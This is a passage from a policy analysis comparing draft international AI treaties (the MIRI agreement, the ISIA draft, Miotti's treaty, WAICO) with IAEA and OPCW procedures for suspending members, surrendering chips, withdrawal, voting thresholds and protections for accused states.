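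Scher and colleagues also suggest an exception for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose political status would complicate its joining. Taiwan is outside the NPT, yet it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and they propose something similar for AI. So a non-party that the coalition badly needs could probably negotiate an exemption from the ban, but a small country with nothing to offer could not.

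Scher and colleagues present access to chips as an incentive to join. Losing that access would be just as effective as a penalty if a state could be expelled, but the draft gives nobody the power to expel one, and a state stops being a party only by withdrawing.

The Council could still disable a party's chips without making it a non-party. Article VII's verification methods include remote deactivation of chips "if compliance cannot be verified". A separate paragraph requires a state to power off its AI hardware when the technical body judges that the available methods cannot provide enough assurance. Neither measure depends on a violation, so a state could lose the use of its chips because it obstructed inspectors or, even if it cooperated fully, because the monitoring technology fell short.

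Remote deactivation would need new hardware. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip-based controls robust enough to deter covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions would be possible in months. A year later, they knew of no significant progress. Until such controls exist, inspectors would have to confirm in person that the chips are off. The chips would still be on the suspected state's territory, so its government could expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on.

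A state that lost its clusters could still keep sets of up to 16 H100s or their equivalent. According to the commentary's calculations, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, under realistic but optimistic assumptions. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, would take about six years.

### What would a state give up by leaving?

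Any party may withdraw from the MIRI agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the state must either remove all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory and place them under Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. The aim is to certify that the state cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

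| | Syria, suspended from the OPCW in 2021 | A state that withdraws under Article XV |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Lost | Lost only if it sat on the Executive Council |
| Place at meetings | Kept | Lost |
| Lawful industry and equipment | Not affected | Chip clusters and chip-making equipment surrendered or destroyed |
| Purchases from other members | Not affected until the recommendation of 2023 | Presumption of denial for AI chips |
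| Duty to admit inspectors | Kept | Ends with membership, after the chips have gone |
| Way back | A decision by the members | Not specified |

For a country with a large AI industry, the losses in the right-hand column would be enormous. Data centres that cost billions of dollars would stand empty.

Article XV of the MIRI agreement addresses a weakness of the IAEA, which a state can leave when it dislikes its punishment, as North Korea did. Leaving the MIRI agreement would harm a state more than nearly any penalty the Council might impose, so a government under pressure would have good reason to stay. A state that left anyway and followed the rules would lose its chips before the inspectors left.

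The state itself has to surrender its chips, but a government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to ship them abroad. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, again citing North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

The draft relies on Article XII (Protective Actions) for such a case. If there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, any party may act to stop it. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and milder steps such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. A party need not wait for the Council's recommendation, but the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

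Article XII applies to parties and non-parties alike, so a state cannot avoid it by joining or leaving. Membership determines whether a state may have chips, but it has much less effect on whether others may attack its data centres.

The agreement would be weakest against its founders. If the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal, no provision would remove it from the Council during the following year. The Council must approve by consensus where a departing state's chips go, so either country could veto the arrangements for its own chips.

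Article XV may also help explain why the draft contains no power of expulsion. It requires a "withdrawing state" to surrender its chips. If the Council could simply expel a violator, that state might be left outside the agreement with all its clusters intact and no further duty to admit inspectors, the outcome the drafters most want to avoid. An expulsion clause would make sense only if the state had to surrender its chips first. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by keeping every violator inside the treaty, and the MIRI agreement has the same effect, though its text does not forbid expulsion.

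### The ISIA draft: eight votes, or perhaps six

The ISIA draft looks more like the OPCW. Its Conference of the Parties, in which every state has one vote, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the Executive Council's 15 members for two-year terms. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

None of the five has a veto. The Council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the Director-General, and a simple majority for nearly everything else. A simple majority can decide that a state has violated the treaty and choose among the four responses, which are the same as in the MIRI agreement. A quorum is two-thirds of the Council, or ten members. The draft does not specify whether a majority means a majority of the whole Council, which would be eight votes, or only of the members present, which could be six votes if only ten members attend.

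| Penalty | Votes needed in the executive organ | Vote in the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension from the IAEA | As few as 13 of 35 | Two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Suspension from the OPCW | 28 of 41 | Two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Surrender of AI hardware, ISIA draft | 8 of 15, or as few as 6 | None |
| Surrender of AI hardware, MIRI agreement | 2 of 2, until the Council expands | None |

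The ISIA draft combines the most severe penalty with the easiest procedure for imposing it. The Council can act without the Conference's approval, though the Conference may "consider compliance matters" that the Council reports to it.

Some of this looks like an oversight. The Council needs a two-thirds vote to exempt a medical AI project from the training limits, but it could order a country to give up its chips with fewer votes. *If Anyone Builds It* says its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and it offers the text only as an illustration.

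This draft gives no member a veto, so the other members could outvote the United States or China, which the MIRI agreement makes impossible. The rules would therefore apply to the two countries with the most advanced AI, but those countries might refuse to join for that reason. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only an agreement that suits their security and economic interests, and they are surely right.

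The omission of suspension is harder to explain here than in the MIRI agreement, because here the parties have votes that could be suspended. A state that the Council had just ordered to surrender its hardware could still vote in the Conference, help elect the next Council, and help revise the annexes, which contain the treaty's technical details. If it sat on the Council, it could also vote on its own case, since no rule requires it to recuse itself.

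Other members could try to block an offending state's re-election to the Council, as OPCW members did to Russia in 2023. That would not work against Russia under the ISIA draft, which gives Russia a permanent seat.

Unlike the MIRI agreement, the ISIA draft makes every party pay a share of the budget, on a scale derived from the UN's. But a party that stopped paying would keep its vote. The IAEA and the OPCW both automatically suspend the vote of a member that falls too far behind on its contributions, and the ISIA draft could adopt the same rule by adding one sentence.

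Members could not easily add a suspension clause later. At least a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and a single vote against defeats it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Any government that feared suspension could therefore block the clause, so founders who want one need to put it in the treaty before anybody signs. Under the MIRI agreement, by contrast, the Council could add one at any time.

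The ISIA draft gives single states less power to refuse permission. The agency, rather than a pair of American and Chinese inspectors, approves training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the state may go ahead. The agency can extend this period any number of times, but the state can appeal to the Director-General or the Council against excessive delay. The draft's verification methods do not include remote deactivation of chips, though the agency can still require a state to power off hardware that the agency cannot monitor properly.

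### Miotti's treaty: an agency still to be negotiated

Miotti's treaty would also ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and would require governments to regulate those above 10^21. The treaty relies mostly on states to police themselves. Governments would report the locations of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, regulate their own developers, and negotiate in good faith about letting independent evaluators in.

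Article VI commits the parties to negotiate an international agency that would verify compliance, research powerful AI systems and adjust the thresholds. It does not specify the agency's organs or voting rules. The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it, so it could bind its parties for years before an agency exists.

In the meantime, nobody would have the authority to penalise a state. Parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the treaty, but it gives their conference no voting rule and no power over violators. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They must also report anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could veto a response. If a party seriously broke the treaty, the others would have to rely on general treaty law, such as the right to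 suspend a treaty after a material breach.

A state would lose little by leaving the treaty. It must give six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that led to its decision, but it keeps all its hardware. The treaty does not reserve chips for parties or restrict sales to outsiders, and it commits the parties to work on distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. A suspended member of the future agency would therefore lose only whatever rights the later negotiations had created.

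Governments might find a treaty like this easier to sign, because they could agree on the limits without first agreeing on who enforces them. But every party would then take part in negotiating the agency's statute, including any that already suspected it might become a target, and each would have an interest in a weak suspension clause or none. The nuclear system developed in the opposite order. The IAEA already existed when governments wrote the non-proliferation treaty, so they could assign the inspections to an agency whose Statute already contained Article XIX.

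### Certifying countries instead of admitting them

Another approach would base the penalty on a country's record rather than its membership. Miotti cites *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify jurisdictions and that governments restrict trade with uncertified ones.

Refusing or withdrawing a certificate could have much of the effect of suspension. A country's exporters would lose customers, but the country could in principle remain a full member, with its vote and its duties. That avoids the central problem with the MIRI agreement, under which access to chips depends on being a party and nobody can take that status away. But the penalty would be only as strong as other governments' willingness to give up trade with the offender. They would presumably find that easier with a small economy than with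 a large one, and states with large economies are already less likely to face suspension from existing organisations.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish an intergovernmental organisation for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela.

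Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan followed, signing on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). By 9 November, the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, 2026).

The Chinese ministry describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software among WAICO's main functions. A ministry spokesman said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation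 and building capacity in developing countries.

These accounts do not cover how a member could lose its rights, and they do not mention inspections or limits on training. On this description, WAICO would be a forum for cooperation rather than an agency that polices its members. A country shut out would keep its chips but lose its say in shared standards and perhaps some technical help.

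## How could the power be used against a disfavoured state?

A disfavoured state is one that other members want to punish whether or not it has broken the rules. They may dislike its government, have a territorial dispute with it, or want to hold back its AI companies. The MIRI agreement and the ISIA draft contain no suspension clause, so the main threat to such a state under either would be the powers over chips, training and inspections. In an agency that copied the IAEA's Article XIX, it could also lose its vote.

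### How a lawful training run could become a violation

The MIRI agreement sets its main limits in numbers. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps prevent disputes about the meaning of words. They are right that inspectors can count FLOP more easily than they can decide whether a breach is "persistent", but the caps can change very quickly.

Article III.4(d) allows the Director-General to immediately change the limits on training, the size at which a state must declare a chip cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The article does not define a security risk, give parties time to adjust, or stop the Director-General from making the same change again on the thirty-first day.

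Suppose a hospital laboratory in a disfavoured country is training a diagnostic model on 16 H100 chips, using a total of 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Article IV.3 allows any run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run takes about six days. On the third day the Director-General lowers the monitoring limit to 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and on the fourth the run passes it. Runs above that limit need a report before they start and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and this one has neither. The technical body can exempt medical projects, but the laboratory had no reason to request an exemption. The government has violated the agreement unless it notices in time and reports and halts the run, as Article IV.2(g) requires.

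A new limit on clusters could put a state in breach in the same way. Scher and colleagues think the threshold might have to fall from 16 H100s to eight. If it did, every undeclared cluster of 12 H100s would immediately breach Article V. States have 120 days to find and register their clusters, but that period starts when the agreement enters into force, so it would give them no time to adjust to a later change.

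Under Article II.2(a), AI development that violates the limits in Article IV without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The text provides no way to rebut this assumption, and Article XII allows cyberattacks and military strikes against activities aimed at superintelligence. The state's accusers would therefore have to prove only that an unauthorised run had exceeded the limits, not that it was aimed at superintelligence. Any attack must still be necessary and proportionate, which would rule out bombing the hospital, but the attacker is the first to judge whether it meets those conditions.

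Exceeding a computation threshold is weak evidence of a state's motive, because experts disagree on where the threshold should be. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent proposals and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some researchers also doubt that computation is a good measure of risk.

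The assumption has a sensible purpose, because inspectors can measure computation but not intentions, and a government that was building superintelligence would surely deny it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and a co-author have argued that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence that their models are safe. But requiring this of a company is much milder than assuming that a government wants to build a system capable of destroying humanity. The drafters could keep most of the benefit by letting the accused state rebut the assumption.

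A stronger defence of movable limits is that a fixed limit would soon permit the systems it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was. After two years, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what had previously taken 9 × 10^24. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months. The United States and China can also each veto the technical body's decisions, so a state with either as a friend on the Council could expect relief from an abusive change, but one that both distrusted could not.

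The ISIA draft, from If Anyone Builds It, contains the same assumption and the same thirty-day power, but it requires only a majority of Council members present and voting to make a change last. If ten of the 15 members attended and four abstained, four votes would be enough.

The rules on research are vaguer than those on training. Article VIII of the MIRI agreement restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, and it forbids parties to teach or publish research that the technical body classes as prohibited. The technical body can also change what counts as prohibited, so a university course could become unlawful during a term.

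Finally, the Council can amend the agreement under Article XIV. The article does not prevent an amendment from applying to chips a state already owns or to its past actions. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that amendments require "substantial support from the parties", because overzealous actors might otherwise impose misguided restrictions. However, the agreement they drafted lets the two founding members amend it alone.

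### Evidence from a rival's intelligence services

Much of the evidence against an accused state would come from other governments' spies. Under Article X, the parties' own information gathering would be a key source for the coalition, and they would use satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations. The technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but no article gives the accused state a similar right to see it.

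The nearest provision is Article XI.2(a), under which the Council provides "appropriate information in its possession" about a dispute. The text does not specify who receives the information or what makes it appropriate. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the division policing research might adopt the "third party rule" of intelligence-sharing agreements, under which nobody may pass on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. This protects sources, but it would let a rival accuse a state on the basis of an intercepted message and then refuse to show the message to that state.

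Protecting whistleblowers creates a similar problem, because it makes false reports harder to expose. The technical body accepts anonymous reports and may reveal an informant's name only when strictly necessary. Informants need this protection if their government might imprison them.

Access to the evidence matters because intelligence can be wrong or forged. In 2003 the IAEA showed that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fakes, which it could do only because it had the documents.

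On the other hand, an agency that refused intelligence would miss much of what states hide. Scher and colleagues note that satellite images and documents from members helped the IAEA investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. An inspection can also clear an innocent state, for example by showing that a warehouse doesn't contain secret chips. Under Article X, the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it has a say in who the inspectors are, and they may report only what is relevant to the agreement.

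This protection has gaps. The Council can find a violation without first ordering an inspection. Inspections require consensus, so either founder could block one that the accused state requested. Inspectors may also find little evidence to confirm or refute a charge about a training run that has ended or a few researchers working on algorithms.

Inspections could become a form of harassment. A party may have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, and the Council can raise that number. Each one would bring foreign officials into sensitive sites at a day's notice. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

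The ISIA draft treats declared training runs more fairly. The agency keeps information about a run to itself unless it decides that the run violates the treaty. It must then give all parties enough information to judge for themselves, so the accused state would see at least part of the case against it. The draft does not require this for undeclared runs, where secret intelligence would matter most.

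### Which states can the Council find in violation?

The MIRI agreement's Council acts by consensus and no rule makes an accused member stand aside, so each member can block any finding against itself or its allies. If the Council grew to five members, five states would have this power.

The inequality matters most when a Council member uses force. Suppose the United States destroyed a data centre in a small country and claimed to be preventing superintelligence. The country could complain under Article XI, which covers misuse of Protective Actions, and the Council would have to review the strike. But the United States could block any finding that the strike was unnecessary or disproportionate.

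Article XII forbids any party from using a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or extracting resources. It also requires the attacker to publish a statement of its targets and its conditions for stopping. These rules would make a dishonest attack easier to recognise, but the Council could not enforce them against one of its own members.

The founders also do much of the verification. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in organisations they consider high-risk, but a challenge inspection in the United States or China needs that country's approval. Article VII allows less intrusive inspection methods at data centres that are sensitive for national security, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parties may see this as unfair.

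A rule making the accused member stand aside would make sense only on a Council of more than two. If the United States and China were the only members, each would be the sole judge of the other. Neither would sign on those terms, and an agreement without both of them would not stop superintelligence.

The need for consensus also protects the allies of either founder, but only where the founders' interests differ. Both might want to stop a third country from building up an AI industry, for example. Under Article VI.7 they could limit the total number of AI chips produced each year, which would favour countries that already had plenty.

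### How few votes could suspend a member?

A minority of the IAEA's members could suspend a disfavoured state, because no member has a veto and abstentions don't count towards the two-thirds majority required. The agency had 181 members in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, and its *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference* set the quorum at a majority of members, or 91. If 91 members attended and 30 abstained, 61 would vote, and 41 of them, or 23% of the membership, would be enough to suspend the state's rights.

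| Members attending | Abstentions | Votes counted | Yes votes needed | Share of all 181 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 0 | 181 | 121 | 67% |
| 128 | 32 | 96 | 64 | 35% |
| 91 | 0 | 91 | 61 | 34% |
| 91 | 30 | 61 | 41 | 23% |

The second row uses roughly the same proportions of absence and abstention as the OPCW's vote on Syria, so it is the most realistic.

When only a quorum of 24 governors attends, the IAEA's Board of Governors needs 13 votes to recommend suspension. Abstentions could also lower this threshold. If eight of the 24 abstained, nine votes would be enough, provided that the Board, like the General Conference, leaves abstentions out of the count.

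The organisers could also choose a favourable moment. A simple majority can add an urgent item to the agenda of a regular session, and members can take it up seven days later, or sooner if two-thirds agree. Delegations normally have to receive the text of a proposal only by the day before the meeting. Any delegate may move to close the debate while others are still waiting to speak. After at most two speeches against closure, a simple majority can end the debate, even if the accused state has not finished its defence.

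In practice, 41 votes would rarely be enough. Under a two-thirds rule, a motion fails if the votes against it exceed half the votes for it. If one of the 30 abstainers had voted no, the motion would have failed by 41 votes to 21. When attendance is exactly 91, a single opponent of the motion can also stop the vote by walking out, because the meeting then has no quorum. At a better-attended meeting, the same walkout would backfire, because it would remove a vote against the motion and leave the quorum intact.

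Abstaining is the easiest way for a small country with no stake in the dispute to avoid offending either side. The rule is therefore most dangerous for a state that has few allies and that most governments do not care about.

### Exclusion without a suspension

Opponents who cannot win a two-thirds vote against a state can instead challenge its delegation's credentials. At the IAEA, a committee of 15 examines credentials and the General Conference decides by simple majority whether to accept them. If 91 members were present and 30 abstained, 31 votes, or 17% of the membership, could reject the delegation's credentials. But the delegation keeps its seat and rights until the General Conference decides, so it can speak and vote on its own case.

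Elections to the Board offer even less protection, because members vote by secret ballot and without nominations. The secret ballot would be hard to object to, since it also protects small states from pressure by large ones.

The country that hosts an organisation can exclude people without a vote. In September 2026 Iran protested that Austria, under American pressure, had kept Iran's nuclear chief out of the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*‘Serious violation’: Iran slams Austria’s barring of nuclear chief from IAEA conference*, 2026). This is only one side's account. The next day PressTV reported that Iran had won a seat on the committee that examines credentials, despite American efforts to prevent it (*Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat as US bid to block election fails*, 2026). If that is right, enough members were willing to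 resist a powerful state for Iran to win the seat.

Neither AI draft has rules on credentials. Under the MIRI agreement, the Council could exclude an ordinary party from its discussions by not inviting it. Invited parties may receive sensitive information relevant to the debate, so an uninvited state could also know less about decisions that affect it.

Exclusion of this kind usually does less harm than a suspension, because the state keeps its other rights and can try again at the next session or election. It becomes a serious abuse when members repeat it year after year, as the UN General Assembly did with South Africa, because the state is then in effect suspended without the safeguards that formal suspension requires.

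### Is abuse or inaction the greater danger?

The misuse that Scher and colleagues discuss is mostly by governments against their own people. They acknowledge that centralising data centres, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. But they argue that the current path is far more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They also suggest safeguards, such as multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency.

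Multilateral control is a reasonable answer to the fear of domestic tyranny, but it does little to protect a disfavoured state. If the members of a council want to harm a country, they would use that control to do it.

Another kind of misuse is prolonging the limits unnecessarily. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that someone may spend resources to keep an agreement in place even after safe AI development has become possible. Countries that were ahead when the limits took effect would have an obvious motive, because the limits would also hold back their competitors.

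Existing organisations do not suspend most violators, which suggests that abuse would be rare. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report the case to the UN Security Council until September 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Members that move this slowly against a state with a long record of violations seem unlikely to rush to suspend an innocent one.

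That record may not carry over to an AI agency. A government gains little when a rival loses its vote in Vienna or The Hague, but it could gain a great deal when a competitor loses its data centres. The AI drafts also allow this heavier penalty without a two-thirds vote of the plenary. Governments might be more hesitant to impose such a severe penalty because they fear being next, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

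The strongest argument for giving an agency these powers anyway is that missing a real violator could be disastrous. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so a council that waited for conclusive proof might wait too long. But this reasoning can also justify punishing states that are probably innocent. Let p be the probability that the accused state is building superintelligence, M the harm from failing to stop it, and W the harm from punishing an innocent state. Punishment has the lower expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, or when p is greater than W/(M + W). If M is 99 times as large as W, the council should punish any state with more than a 1% probability of guilt. If the probability were just above 1% in each case, about 99 of every 100 states it punished would be innocent.

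The calculation is valid, but it assumes that the council must either punish the state or do nothing. An inspection harms an innocent state much less than losing its chips would, and it can raise or lower p substantially before the council decides. The calculation also counts only the harm to the accused in W. If governments saw innocent states losing their data centres, some would refuse to join and others would hide chips, which would make a secret project harder to find.

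Finke argues that states become more likely to break an agreement's rules if it leaves them too little sovereignty, especially while members cannot switch off one another's chips by technical means. In those circumstances, Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. If a council wrongly brands a state a violator, that state loses much of this reason to comply.

A disfavoured state might also leave the agency. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, rather than the 12 in the MIRI agreement, so that members could respond in time if an outside country started building a large data centre. A shorter notice period would let both victims of abuse and states that were cheating leave sooner. Other governments may refuse to accept that a state has left. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

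Under the MIRI agreement, a wrongly punished state would gain little by leaving lawfully, because it would first have to give up its chip clusters and could still face attack afterwards. It might do better to stay in and hide what it could, or to turn the inspectors away. Either choice would leave other members knowing less about its chips and make an innocent state look guilty.

Fear of acting too late is a better justification for fast temporary measures than for fast permanent ones. The MIRI agreement already lets the technical body pause a monitored training run that shows worrying signs, and requires a state to power off hardware that inspectors cannot properly check. These powers can also be abused, but a state can restart a paused run if the accusation proves false. Once inspectors have confirmed that the chips are off, the Council has time to hear the state's answer before deciding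 whether to take the chips away.

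## What procedural protections do the blueprints give?

Under both the MIRI agreement and the ISIA draft, an accused state gets notice of the complaint and five days to reply. A council could then take the state's AI chips without giving it time to correct the breach, and neither draft provides an appeal. The chemical weapons treaty gives an accused state more protection, although the state risks losing much less.

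### What would an accused state want?

Before anyone judges its case, a state would want stated grounds, a list of the conduct that can lead to a penalty, so that members cannot invent an offence afterwards. It would want notice of the accusation while it can still answer, and time to correct a breach in case it made a mistake or did not know what a private company was doing. Independent fact-finding would keep the accuser from establishing the facts alone. Access to the evidence would let the state expose a forgery or an honest error, and a hearing would let it explain itself to the people who will decide.

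Other protections govern the decision itself. If one organ recommends a penalty and another imposes it, a faction that controls only the first cannot punish a state on its own. A supermajority requirement protects a state that only a slim majority of members dislike. Recusal rules stop states with a stake in the case from voting on it. Limits on which rights can be taken away prevent members from using a small offence to strip a state of all of them.

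If an organ misreads the treaty in making its decision, outside legal review lets a court correct the error afterward. A set procedure for restoration keeps a temporary penalty from becoming permanent merely because nobody agrees to lift it.

The table scores four texts against this list. It covers suspension for the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention. For the AI drafts, it covers the penalties in Article XI.3, such as the surrender of hardware. "Partly" means a protection is optional, incomplete or limited to some cases.

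| Protection | IAEA Statute | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI agreement | ISIA draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | Yes: persistent violation | Yes: a missed deadline | Partly: any violation | Partly: any violation |
| Notice | Partly: before assistance stops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to correct | Partly: before assistance stops | Yes | No | No |
| Independent fact-finding | Partly: for safeguards breaches | Partly: optional | Partly: optional | Partly: optional |
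| Access to the evidence | No | Partly: inspection reports | No | Partly: declared training runs |
| Hearing | No | Yes: the Council must consult the state | Partly: five days to reply | Partly: five days to reply |
| Separate organs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supermajority | Yes: two-thirds of the plenary vote | Yes: two-thirds in both organs | Yes: consensus, at first of two states | No |
| Recusal | No | Partly: votes to stop an inspection | No | No |
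| Limit on rights taken | No | Partly: membership itself is safe | No | No |
| Outside legal review | Yes: disputes go to a court | Partly: if both sides agree | No | No |
| Path to restoration | No | Partly: ends once the state acts | No | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers all twelve protections at least in part, while the IAEA Statute lacks five and each AI draft lacks seven. UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) praises the Convention's clear division of work between organs and its elaborate fact-finding system, and the table supports that judgement.

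The twelve protections are not equally valuable, although a simple count weights them equally. A close ally of China or the United States might give up most of them for the MIRI agreement's consensus rule. Members can also add protections that a treaty lacks. When the OPCW suspended Syria, its decision listed the three rights that Syria lost and the conditions for getting them back, although the Convention required neither.

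### An undeclared cluster under the MIRI agreement

Suppose a middle-sized country has joined the MIRI agreement but has no seat on the Executive Council. A neighbour's intelligence service learns that a warehouse there contains 200 H100 chips, worth about $6 million, which the government never declared. The agreement requires any cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. A private company rents the warehouse without the government's knowledge.

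Under Article XI.1 of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the neighbour notifies the government and sends its concern to the Director-General and the Council. The government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification. In that time its officials must find the company, enter the building, count the chips and work out how the company has used them. The draft allows no extension, even if the government says in good faith that it needs another week.

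This reply is the accused state's only guaranteed chance to answer. If the neighbour is not satisfied, it can ask the Council under Article XI.2 to help adjudicate. The Council may have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. It does not have to do any of this, or to invite the accused state to the sessions.

The Council's members, at first the United States and China, then weigh the evidence. Article XI.3 applies if the Council "determines there was a violation", but sets no standard of proof. The draft sets loose standards for other measures. A challenge inspection requires "credible information", and a Protective Action, such as a cyberattack on a data centre, requires "credible evidence".

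The Council has no deadline, so it could order the country on the sixth day to give up the chips, or leave the accusation unresolved for a year. It does not have to publish its reasons.

If the company later proved that the chips were in transit to a declared facility and that a shipping agent had lost the paperwork, no court or plenary could reverse the Council's order. The Council presumably could, but "proactive" decisions require consensus, and returning the chips would probably count as one. In that case, either founder, China or the United States, could stop the country from getting the chips back, even though both had to agree to the punishment.

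Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the accusation would go through the same steps with the same deadlines. A simple majority of the Council could order the surrender or later undo it, so a wrongful penalty would be easier both to impose and to correct than under the MIRI agreement.

### The same accusation under the chemical weapons procedure

If the warehouse were instead suspected of holding undeclared chemical weapons, the neighbour could ask the government directly for an explanation under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government must reply within ten days. The neighbour could also go through the Executive Council, which must forward the request within 24 hours, and the government would again have ten days to reply.

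If the neighbour finds the answer inadequate, it can ask the Council to seek more information. The Council may then have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine all available data and write a factual report. If that does not settle the matter, the neighbour can request a special session of the Council. The accused state is entitled to take part in that session even if it has no seat on the Council.

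After 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent, the neighbour can ask for a special session of the Conference. A third of the members must support the request, and the session must open within 30 days. Article IX also lets any member ask the Council to clear up a concern about that member's own compliance, so an accused state does not have to wait for its accuser to act.

The procedure for inspections is much faster. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the whole Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

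Only specially designated inspectors may carry out challenge inspections under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex*. The accused state can keep them outside the site while it negotiates how much they may see, but it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The final report goes to all members, including the accused state and its accuser, and both may take part in the Council's review.

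The review also covers the accuser's conduct. If the Council concludes that the accuser abused its right to an inspection, it must consider whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. Neither AI draft includes such a penalty for a false accusation.

If the inspectors find chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Council to consult the country. The country can be suspended only if it then misses a deadline, as Syria did.

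| | MIRI agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to explain | 5 days | 10 days, with further rounds possible |
| Approval for an inspection | Consensus of the Council | None, unless 31 of 41 members stop it |
| Access for inspectors | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | Within 108 hours of their arrival |
| Time to correct the breach | None required | Set by the Council (90 days for Syria) |
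| Who imposes the penalty | The Council | The Conference, on the Council's recommendation |
| Earliest possible penalty | About five days after the complaint | After a missed deadline and a plenary vote |

The Convention makes it easy to start an inspection but slow to impose a penalty. Under the MIRI agreement, an inspection needs as much agreement on the Council as a penalty does. Once the Council approves an inspection, inspectors get access faster than they would under the Convention, but either founder can block the approval.

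The Convention's advantage is partly untested. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether governments would keep to the timetable in a serious dispute.

### What protections does the MIRI agreement offer?

In one respect, the MIRI agreement treats an accused state better than the Convention does. Under Article X.3, both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, whereas the OPCW's Director-General chooses the team. The middle-sized country could then refuse an inspector it suspected of spying for its neighbour. A guilty state could use the same right to stall, so the technical body keeps lists of inspectors that parties have already approved.

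A state that has been attacked can also use the complaint procedure. Article XI.1 covers misuse of Protective Actions, so the country could make a formal complaint if the neighbour sabotaged the warehouse without good reason. The neighbour would then face the same deadlines of 36 hours and five days.

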